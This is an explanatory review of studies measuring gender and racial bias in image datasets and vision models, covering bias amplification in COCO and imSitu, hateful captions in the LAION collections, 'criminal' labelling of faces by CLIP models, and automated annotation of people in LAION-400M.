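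Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the predictions without retraining the model. Their algorithm required the predicted gender ratio for each label to stay within 0.05 of the training ratio. It penalised combinations of label and gender that the model predicted too often, labelled all the pictures again, and repeated this up to 100 times. On the test pictures it reduced mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training data.

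### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the COCO predictions and found serious problems with this measure. One problem is that it treats an object as skewed towards whichever gender appears in more than half of its pictures. Men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, so the measure classed ovens as male. But COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women, so 56% is lower than chance predicts. The model exaggerated the real association between ovens and women, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

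The 2017 measure also mixes two kinds of error. A model may predict the wrong object because of the person's gender, or the wrong gender because of the object. Wang and Russakovsky calculate them separately:

- Gender → object: P(model predicts object | actual gender) − P(object | actual gender)
- Object → gender: P(model predicts gender | actual object) − P(gender | actual object)

A positive difference counts as amplification if the pair co-occurs more often than chance predicts, and the sign is reversed if it co-occurs less often. The score in each direction is the average over all pairs.

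Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, which Zhao and colleagues reported as amplification. But the model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, when 0.32% contained one. For pictures that did contain a keyboard, it predicted a man 78% of the time, when men appeared in 70% of them. The fault was therefore in predicting gender, and a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it. Men were also about as common in keyboard pictures as in the whole collection, where they make up about 70%.

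The model had over-predicted men, labelling 75.6% of the pictures "man" when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky raised the score that a picture needed to count as "man" until the totals matched. This alone reduced the COCO amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, a better result than the 2017 correction achieved. A badly set threshold therefore caused most of the average effect in COCO. It cannot explain the cooking result, because imSitu also has more men than women, yet its cooking predictions moved towards women.

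In another test, masks hid the people in the training pictures. The 2017 measure of bias rose from 0.010 to 0.019 because objects influenced the gender predictions more (a directional score of 0.049, up from 0.027), as the model had few other cues to gender. Gender influenced the object predictions slightly less. Software that never predicts gender avoids the first kind of error.

Even the corrected measure depends on the choice of baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, then calculated the object-to-gender score with occupations in place of objects. The model scored +0.137 when the baseline was equal numbers of "he" and "she", and −0.125 when it was US employment figures. A model can also score zero and still be unfair, because reproducing skewed data exactly does not amplify the skew.

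### When amplification occurs

It is hard to work out why classifiers exaggerate a skew using photographs of people, because nobody can vary the skew and keep everything else fixed. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, therefore used an artificial group in place of gender. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, divided the categories at random into two classes, and inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. In one experiment they inverted 20% of one class and 80% of the other, so that inversion predicted the class despite having no real connection with it.

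The experiments measured only the direction from group to class. The networks produced no amplification when the data was unskewed, and they consistently amplified the skew at intermediate levels. Amplification was strongest early in training. The network quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern and did badly on the others, which suggests that it learned to spot inversion before it learned to recognise objects. Amplification fell as it learned the objects.

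Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the objects formed the groups. This time, the network reduced the skew early in training. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification began to rise once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and became positive in the stronger blends. Models therefore seem to amplify a skew mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class. In real photographs, the risk would be greatest for activities that are harder to recognise than the person's perceived gender.

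Very small and very large networks amplified the skew more than medium-sized ones did, the very small ones probably because they could learn only the easy feature. More data reduced the amplification beyond a certain point. The training setting that gave the best accuracy was not the one that gave the least amplification, so developers may have to give up some of one to improve the other. These experiments covered only two classes and two groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) later derived a mathematical account of when amplification occurs and checked it against experiments.

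### Why equal numbers did not remove the effect

An obvious remedy is to balance the data so that each label has equal numbers of men and women. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this remedy with a measure that considers all of a picture's labels together. They trained one network, which they call an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the correct labels without seeing the picture. In COCO, for example, plates appear disproportionately with women, so the label "plate" is a clue. A second attacker made the same guess from the outputs of a model trained to recognise objects or activities. To make the comparison fair, they added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's outputs. Amplification is the second attacker's success rate minus the first's. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

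| Training data | Men / women | Guessed from labels | Guessed from model outputs | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification did not fall in either collection. Balancing did make the COCO model's outputs reveal less about gender, but it also discarded nearly three quarters of the COCO pictures and made the model less accurate.

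The absolute size of the gaps is less certain. The attackers received the model's raw scores as input, but the labels they received were only yes-or-no. Raw scores carry more information, so the method may overstate amplification. This possible bias applies equally to the original and balanced data, so it does not undermine the finding that balancing failed to help.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on unlabelled features. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will still predict cooking too often for women. A feature has to be labelled before anyone can balance it, and COCO labels only 80 kinds of object.

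They had more success with adversarial training, which penalises a model when another network can recover gender from the model's internal representation of a picture. This reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, with a small loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' correction did not reduce amplification on this measure (13.2, compared with 12.9 before), which suggests that it adjusted the totals without removing the cues.

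### Gender cues in colour, pose and background

To find where these cues are, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, 2022) removed parts of the COCO pictures and trained classifiers to predict the gender label from what remained. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen picture labelled "female" a higher female score than a randomly chosen one labelled "male". Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

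| Information available | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| List of the objects present | 75.4% |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Pose alone, resized and centred | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

Even the average colour contains some information about gender, probably because many of the men are on grassy sports fields and many of the women are in close-up. But the 58% it reaches is not far above chance, and the objects and background matter much more. Ten randomly chosen objects also reached 58%, and 30 reached 66.8%.

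This makes it difficult to remove gender from a picture. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that a table may hold a sensitive attribute in its own column, whereas a picture mixes it with everything else. When Meister and colleagues applied the adversarial method directly to pictures, 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background, partly because the background takes up most of a typical picture. The method still removed about a fifth of the background, which may contain the objects that the model is supposed to recognise.

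Meister and colleagues therefore recommend taking gender into account during training and reporting accuracy separately for each group. They do not claim that every cue is harmful or that a model trained for another task will use it.

### REVISE and what it leaves to people

An auditor can look for many of these patterns before training a model. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a free tool that reports unusual patterns in a set of annotated pictures. The tool checks how often objects appear, how large they are and what appears with them. It also compares how different groups of people appear, and shows where the pictures come from and, in some cases, whether locals or visitors took them.

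Besides counting how often people and objects appear together, REVISE measures the distance between them, adjusted for their sizes, as a rough sign of whether the person is using the object. In OpenImages, another large photograph collection, men and women appeared with organs (the musical instrument) about equally often, but men were closer to the organs by this measure. The pictures showed men playing them, while women were often just nearby. In a check on six kinds of object, distance identified real interactions with 67% to 88% accuracy.

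REVISE also found a problem with the labels that the gender audits rely on. Annotators often recorded a gender for people who were too small to identify or whose faces the software could not detect. They chose "male" for 77% of these people in COCO and 69% in OpenImages. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators default to "male", but according to Meister and colleagues, men make up 69% and 63% of the two collections overall, which weakens the evidence. Still, some of the skew in the data comes from annotators' guesses, which a model trained on the labels will also learn.

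A person has to decide which of the reported patterns matter. In one photograph collection, the tag "mosque" was 30 times as common for Iran as for other countries, which may simply be accurate. For occupations, the auditor must decide whether the dataset should show the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues say that nobody can automate this judgement. The right remedy also depends on how the dataset will be used. Removing people from pictures may be sensible for an object-recognition test, but not for a self-driving car.

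The auditor should also check the results against other work. REVISE reports that men take up about twice as much of the picture as women in COCO (26.8% and 13.8%), while Meister and colleagues report that women take up more (18% and 13%). The two teams may have selected different people, or one may have reversed the labels. REVISE can also examine only what a person or model has labelled. *GELDA* (2023) describes a later tool that uses language and vision models to propose and label the attributes. It needs no existing annotations, but it adds those models' own errors.

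### Retests in newer models

These early audits used old image networks, but cues in the pictures still affect newer ones. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) compares three networks on COCO. The older ResNet-50 had a gender leakage score of 13.4, and the newer and more accurate ConvNeXt-B scored 18.2. Giving more weight to under-represented examples reduced these scores to 8.3 and 12.9, which still left much of the leakage.

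Rebalancing works better when developers know the cue and can control it. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports gains from rebalancing pictures of digits in which colour was a misleading clue, with larger gains when the skew was stronger. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) reports that a balancing method reduced the gender gap in a face classifier by 44% and raised its accuracy. Gender was the label itself, so the developers could balance it directly. These results are consistent with the failure on COCO, where there were many cues and most were unlabelled.

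A model keeps a skew it learned earlier even when the test pictures are balanced. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested CLIP on a subset of COCO with equal numbers of men and women. The accuracy gap between pictures of men and pictures of women still varied with how strongly each gender was associated with the surroundings, measured by PMI. Objects and backgrounds can also distort the tests. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), altering objects changed CLIP's measured gender bias by up to 25%, and altering backgrounds by up to 51%.

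Strictly speaking, researchers can measure amplification only if they know the training data. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) applies amplification measures to 13 captioning systems on COCO, but notes that three of them, including LLaVA, did not learn from COCO's captions. For those three, the scores show how the systems differ from COCO, not whether they exaggerate a skew in their own training data. Claims that image generators amplify stereotypes have a similar problem.

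Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested what newer models do with unclear pictures. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations and showed them to four small, openly available models that accept images and text. When asked to describe the picture, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When told to guess, all four mostly answered "male":

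| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses, range over four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |

These models leaned towards men in general, much as the 2017 COCO model did before Wang and Russakovsky reset its threshold. If they had exaggerated the skew of each occupation, they would have called nearly all the hairdressers women and nearly all the pilots men. Their internal representations often leaned female for occupations such as babysitting, but this signal weakened in the later layers, before the models produced their answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the guesses with US employment, not with the models' training data. The pictures came from an image generator, and although a person removed any with visible signs of gender,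 subtler cues may have remained.

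## LAION-400M and LAION-2B: does a larger web collection contain more hateful text?

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, learned from 400 million captioned pictures that OpenAI gathered from the web and never published. LAION, a German non-profit, built a public substitute. Its first large collection, LAION-400M, has about 414 million image-text pairs. The English part of its later LAION-5B, called LAION-2B-en, has 2.32 billion. Anyone could read the captions in both, and developers had trained models of the same design on each. Auditors could therefore check whether the larger collection contained more hateful text and whether the models trained on it were worse too.

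### How LAION chose its pairs

LAION extracted image links and their alt-text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Much alt-text makes a poor caption because website owners often paste in a file name or fill it with search terms, so LAION used CLIP to discard images whose alt-text did not match.

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text into another list of the same length. Training pushes the two lists to point in the same direction when the picture and text belong together. The similarity of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

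similarity = (image · text) ÷ (length of image list × length of text list)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction, but even good captions often score below 0.3. LAION-400M includes only pairs that scored at least 0.30, and LAION-2B-en includes only those that scored at least 0.28. LAION published links to the images rather than the images, along with the captions, each pair's similarity score, and an automatic estimate of whether the image was "not safe for work" (NSFW), which mostly means pornographic.

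The similarity filter checks only that the words fit the picture, so a pornographic image with an accurate caption passes. It may also favour demeaning captions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, scored two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. Only the second would have entered LAION-400M. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second caption also mentions her smile and orange suit, which are visible in the photograph and probably raised the score. The auditors wrote both captions, so the example shows that the filter can let such a caption through, but not how often it does.

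### What the 2021 audit found by searching

Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words into LAION's search page for LAION-400M. "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "Aunty" and "Mummy" all returned pornographic images, and some results showed rape. The search page used CLIP to choose images, so the results could reflect CLIP's associations as well as the contents of the collection.

To separate the two, they downloaded all the captions and links and counted. They picked out captions containing a search word, then checked the caption and link for any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult". ("Desi" is a word for South Asian people.)

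| Search word | Captions | With a listed term | Of those, NSFW "unlikely" according to LAION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 (79%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 (59%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 (38%) |

The auditors took the last column as evidence that LAION's estimates were unreliable, and their own word list may be unreliable too. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and if the software matched parts of words, it would have found "hot" in every link that contained "photo". A more cautious figure uses only LAION's estimates, which marked at least 918 of the "Latina" pairs (2.4%) as definitely NSFW, while LAION put the rate for the whole collection below 1%. Sexual content does seem to be more common in the "Latina" pairs, but probably less so than the 28% suggests.

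While looking through the images, the auditors also found harmless pictures with obscene captions, which a check of the images alone would miss. The work was slow and unpleasant, and they reported nausea and headaches. LAION estimated that it could add another billion image-text pairs for $5,000. People could not manually review a collection that could grow that cheaply, and the next audit relied on software.

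### Counting hateful captions

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*. They drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and the 128 files in LAION-2B-en, which gave them samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions.

They ran every caption through pysentimiento, a free program trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives three probabilities: that a text is hateful, that it targets particular people, and that it is aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold:

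Hate Content Rate = 100 × captions scoring above the threshold ÷ captions sampled

The auditors mainly used a threshold of 0.5 and counted a caption if any of its three scores exceeded it. Their examples show that this rule covers a wide range of text. A headline claiming that government money would go to "illegal immigrants" scored 0.90 for hatefulness, and several pornographic captions scored higher. A plea to tell a man to burn his trousers also counted, with a score of 0.52 for aggression.

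The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.292% to 0.304%. For LAION-2B-en it was 0.344%, with an interval from 0.341% to 0.347%. The paper's summary says that hateful content increased by "nearly 12%", which is the smallest of several ways to express the difference:

| Comparison | Calculation | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest ends of the two intervals | (0.341 − 0.304) ÷ 0.304 | 12% |
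| Best estimates | (0.344 − 0.298) ÷ 0.298 | 15% |
| Furthest ends of the two intervals | (0.347 − 0.292) ÷ 0.292 | 19% |
| Percentage points | 0.344 − 0.298 | 0.046 points |

Choosing the nearest ends was cautious, but the result is easy to misread. The Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a fellow, announced that harmful content appeared "at a significantly higher rate — nearly 12%" in the larger collection. This is a relative increase, equal to 46 more hateful captions in every 100,000, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 12% of the captions were hateful.

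Sampling error cannot explain the difference between the collections. The larger one had the higher rate at every threshold and for all three kinds of text, and the rates of individual files clustered tightly around each collection's average. The exact rates are less certain because the paper reports the same two figures for hateful text alone and for any of the three kinds. These figures should differ, since some captions, like the one about the trousers, count only as aggressive or targeted.

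The total number of flagged captions grew far more than the rate did. If the rates hold across the full collections, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million flagged captions and LAION-2B-en about 8 million, or six and a half times as many. Most of that growth comes from the larger collection having 5.6 times as many captions. The total might matter to someone worried about a model memorising particular texts, but the rate matters more for the average content of the training data, and it changed only slightly.

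### What an image filter leaves behind

LAION recommended that users drop images with an NSFW score of 0.5 or more, which its classifier assigns based on the image alone. In *Into the LAION's Den*, a later version of the audit, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) checked how this filtering affects the captions in their sample of LAION-2B-en.

Among the images that the filter would remove, 6.25% had captions that scored above 0.5 for hatefulness, about 26 times the rate of 0.24% among the images it would keep. If the overall rate of hateful captions is 0.344%, the filter would remove less than 2% of the pairs and leave about 70% of the hateful captions in the dataset. Birhane and colleagues read some captions in the "safe" part that described sexual violence against women next to inoffensive images.

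They recommend filtering text and images together, but warn that any filter can also erase the language of marginalised groups. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, filtered both when they built a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. They discarded about 19% of the downloaded pairs as unsafe, which suggests that how "unsafe" is defined matters at least as much as whether text or images are filtered.

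### Faces labelled "criminal"

The 2023 audit also compared two ViT-L/14 models, one trained on each collection, to see whether the defect carried over from the data to the models. The test pictures came from the Chicago Face Database, which has photos of 597 volunteers who wore identical grey T-shirts and stated their own race and gender. Each model matched every face to one of eight captions, such as "a photo of a criminal". Seven of the captions used labels from OpenAI's own test of CLIP: animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The auditors added the eighth label, "human being".

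With the larger collection, the mean score for "criminal" on Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65, on a scale where the eight scores for a face add up to 1. "Criminal" became the top label for 77.4% of Black men, up from 14.0%, and for 41.3% of Black women, up from 21.2%. The share of all faces labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories also rose, from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer checking only the usual benchmark would have seen an improvement.

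The auditors acknowledged that a different choice of labels, wording or model could reverse these results. They tested two smaller designs the following year, and the result did reverse. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, report how often "criminal" was the top label:

| Model | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | White men, 400M | White men, 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
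| ViT-B/16 | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
| ViT-B/32 | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

The two smaller models, with about 150 million parameters each against 428 million for ViT-L/14, called fewer men criminals after training on more data. But the gap between Black and white men widened in ViT-B/32, from 10 percentage points to 46, because the rate for white men fell much further. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced that models trained on larger datasets are more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but for Black men this was true of only one of the three models, ViT-L/14.

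The paired models also differed in how long they had trained. According to the model file names, the LAION-2B-en version of ViT-L/14 trained on 32 billion examples, counting repeats, and the LAION-400M version trained on about 13 billion. Gadre and colleagues list two such models that both trained on 13 billion examples, and their ImageNet accuracy is 72.8% for the smaller collection and 73.1% for the larger. Longer training probably explains part of the gain in accuracy, and it may explain part of the rise in "criminal" labels.

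Birhane and colleagues found that the animal labels, which recall some of the worst historical insults, scored close to zero in every model. This is reassuring about comparisons to animals, but it has no bearing on the labels "criminal" and "suspicious person".

### Is size the cause?

Size alone cannot raise the share of hateful captions. If LAION had taken five times as many pairs from the same pages with the same filter, the expected share would have stayed the same, so something besides the size must have changed.

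One possible explanation for the higher rate is that LAION lowered its similarity cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28. When it built LAION-400M, LAION wrote that 0.28 or 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases, but that it preferred the stricter value. Another is that LAION drew on worse parts of the web as it expanded. Birhane and colleagues suggest both. An auditor could easily test the first, since LAION lists a similarity score for every pair, by dropping the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score below 0.30 and recalculating the rate. If the rate fell to about 0.298%, the looser cut-off would be enough to explain the increase.

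The classifier is another weak point. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how pysentimiento performs on different varieties of English, and hate-speech classifiers often mistake dialect for abuse. Hateful text is so rare in these datasets that if the program wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, about 30% of the flagged captions would be mistakes. A slight change in the mix of dialects or topics could then produce a difference of 0.046 points without any increase in hateful text. The auditors encourage others to repeat the count with different classifiers.

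Studies of trained models mostly find that the source of the data matters more than the amount. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with models trained on the two LAION collections. They measured how often each model gave crime-related labels to faces from two datasets, FairFace and PATA, and how much this differed between racial groups. They expressed the difference as a skew, averaged over all pairs of groups. A skew of 0.5 means that one group receives the label 50% more often than another.

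| Faces | Model | Crime labels, 400M → 2B | Racial skew, 400M → 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 6% → 5% | 1.64 → 1.30 |
| FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 3% → 3% | 2.76 → 4.02 |
| PATA | ViT-B/32 | 8% → 7% | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| PATA | ViT-L/14 | 8% → 7% | 2.18 → 4.64 |

More data never increased the share of faces given a crime label, but the labels became more uneven in three of the four comparisons. The 3% for ViT-L/14 is far below the 77% that Birhane and colleagues found for Black men using a model with the same design and training data, but the two tests used different faces and captions. The high figures are therefore best read as showing how the model labels faces when nearly every available caption is an insult. They still show a racial difference, but they don't predict how often the model would label someone a criminal in ordinary use.

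Al Sahili and colleagues call the data source the main driver of bias, because replacing OpenAI's pairs with LAION's changed the pattern of bias even when the number of pairs and the model's design stayed the same. The direction of the change is less clear, and neither source is better on every test. Their summary says that LAION's data improved gender fairness and worsened racial skew, but their results for crime labels in ViT-L/14 on FairFace show the reverse: gender skew rose from 0.23 to 2.18, and racial skew fell from 5.28 to 2.76. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people throughout that collection, also summarises the finding as more gender bias with LAION's data and more racial bias with OpenAI's.

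*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a broader comparison. It tested 131 CLIP models for associations between groups and pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted the results best, and the model's design mattered little. Datasets that developers had filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce stronger associations. Some of the tests cover harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones, so the total doesn't measure only prejudice.

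Filtering seems to work better against shortcuts. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models on pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. Models trained on more data tended to do better on the worst group (a correlation of 0.41), but model size made almost no difference (0.05). Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. The models differed in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who filters for accuracy could plausibly reduce reliance on backgrounds while strengthening social stereotypes.

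Some evidence suggests that dataset size itself matters. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models and found that human-like snap judgements about invisible traits, such as trustworthiness, emerged only in those trained on the largest dataset. A model may need many examples to learn a subtle association. If so, a larger dataset would make a model more biased even if the rate of bad content stayed the same, and counting captions could not detect the effect.

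The 2023 audit convincingly shows that LAION-2B-en has a slightly higher rate of flagged captions than LAION-400M, but two collections are too few to show that larger collections are generally more hateful. The evidence that hateful captions cause models to label faces "criminal" is weaker still, because nobody removed those captions and retrained the models. The labels may come from other content, such as news photographs with accurate captions.

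### Who can still look at the data

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took its collections offline. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and other partners.

These audits were possible only because LAION had published its data. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues wrote that outsiders could not inspect the collections behind Google's ALIGN and Imagen or OpenAI's DALL-E, although the public could use some of the resulting products. OpenAI did release its CLIP model, which Sarridis and colleagues downloaded and tested in 2026, but they still list its training data as proprietary. Researchers can therefore measure how CLIP differs from the LAION models, but they cannot inspect OpenAI's 400 million pairs to find out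 why.

Even public collections are only partly open to inspection. Birhane and colleagues put the storage needed for LAION-2B-en at 6.2 terabytes, and they lacked the resources to examine the full set of images. Gadre and colleagues published their pool as a list of links and captions, much as LAION had. To build it, they tried to download about 40 billion images and ended up with 16.8 billion image-caption pairs. Links keep breaking, so an auditor working a few years later may have every caption but only some of the images that the model was trained on.

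## LAION-400M: how well training data predicts gender bias in image models

An auditor who reads only captions can count hateful words but cannot tell who is in the pictures. To find out, Leander Girrbach, Stephan Alaniz and three colleagues used software to label the people in LAION-400M, as described in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (October 2025). Their copy, downloaded in September 2022, held 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the original. They then tested whether the share of women in pictures captioned with a given word predicts how strongly an image model links that word with women or men.

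### Labelling 200 million people

The detection program YOLO11 drew 276.8 million boxes, one around each person it found. Girrbach and colleagues set it to include uncertain detections because they could remove false ones later. They then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because tests on shrunken pictures showed that automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

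The team labeled these boxes with a small classifier trained on labels from larger models. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, each sorted 3 million boxes into "male", "female", "mixed" and "unclear". The prompt told the models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) to name a gender only if they were sure and could see cues. All three gave the same label to about 73% of the boxes. The team picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and trained the classifier on 80,000 of them.

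The classifier matched 97.2% of the labels on boxes held back for testing. That figure overstates its accuracy, because most of those boxes were easy for three models to label, and the test labels came from those models' vote. Against human labels, it scored 95% on the Phase dataset and 90% on FACET. The team reviewed the disagreements in FACET and attributed some of them to errors in the human labels.

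Race was harder to label. The team used seven categories that, like those in earlier datasets, mix skin colour, geography and ethnicity. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, collected a million boxes for each category, and kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The resulting classifier was 87.3% accurate on its test boxes. In a check against human labels, people agreed with the classifier about as well as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.638 and 0.654 respectively), though neither agreement was strong.

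### Who appears, and with which words

Men make up about 42% of the labelled boxes and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. More than half the boxes show no clear sign of race. White people account for about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier wrongly labelled White people "unclear" more often than it did other groups, so their true share is probably higher. The mix was similar in CC12M, a separate web collection of 12 million pairs, when labelled with the same software.

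Girrbach and colleagues next picked out captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection:

change = (share of images with crime words ÷ share of all images) − 1

| Group | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
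| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If men appeared in 54% of the images that show only one gender, a 57% increase would bring their share to about 85% among those with crime words. The people in these images are not necessarily criminals, because the list of crime words includes "prosecution" and "acquittal", which could accompany a photograph of a lawyer, and "battery" and "assassin", which also appear in advertisements and video games.

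The Middle Eastern figure, a threefold over-representation, needs the most careful interpretation. The classifier learned this category from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many of those pictures are probably news photographs of war. It may therefore treat soldiers or rubble as signs of the category and apply the label too often in pictures paired with crime-related words. The test boxes came from similar captions, so the accuracy score would not reveal this shortcut. An effect this large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but its exact size is uncertain.

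The tone of the captions also differed. Among non-neutral captions, VADER, a program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words, rated 33% of men's captions and 21% of women's as negative. The rate for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any group. However, a hate-speech classifier scored women's captions higher for hatefulness than men's, and many of the high scores came from pornographic text. Captions of women can evidently be more positive on average and still contain more abuse, which can't be detected from a single sentiment score.

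### Looking for topics without a word list

Searching for a list of crime words finds only associations that someone thought to look for. To search more widely, the team drew a red frame around each person and had a vision-language model describe that person. Other software converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

They then trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few "features", here about 20 or 30, chosen from a very large set. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to stand for a recurring theme, such as a sport. The team matched the features to 2,392 standard topic labels and calculated the PMI between each topic and each of 14 groups (two genders in each of seven racial categories). They averaged the results over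 24 autoencoders and condensed each group's top 20 topics into five by hand.

The condensed list links Black men with basketball, football and assault; Middle Eastern men with Islam, weapons and the military; and White women with beauty pageants and pregnancy. Girrbach and colleagues take the generic topics for White people, such as health and ageing, as a sign that White people are the default in the collection.

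The full lists are messier than the condensed version. The three strongest topics for Black women were "curriculum", "curling" and "volcanic eruption", none of which reached the condensed version. "Sports/gymnastics" did, apparently because of "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)". The descriptions probably mentioned hoop earrings, rings and curly hair. The team caught a similar mistake for Southeast Asians, where "java (programming language)" referred to the island of Java. Some regional topics were also to be expected, since the race labels came from captions that named countries. The method is good for finding leads, but someone has to read the underlying descriptions before trusting a topic.

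### From the data to the model

Girrbach and colleagues measured the skew in the data for a word such as "nurse" by taking every caption containing it, keeping the images that showed only women or only men, and calculating the percentage of those that showed women. Most of the words name social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and came from a study of online image search. Of these, 2,261 appeared in at least 100 captions.

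They measured the skew in CLIP models with a standardised difference, d(c), where c is the word:

d(c) = (mean similarity to women's pictures − mean similarity to men's pictures) ÷ standard deviation over all the pictures

Suppose the similarity between "nurse" and pictures averages 0.24 for pictures of women and 0.21 for pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Then d is 1, meaning that the model places the word one standard deviation closer to women. A negative d means that the word is closer to men. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because CLIP's similarity scores fall within a narrow range that varies from word to word.

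For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the two measures had a correlation of 0.84 when the test pictures also came from LAION-400M. R², which measures how well a straight line fits the data, was 0.71. With two outside sets of pictures, R² was 0.57 and 0.64. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

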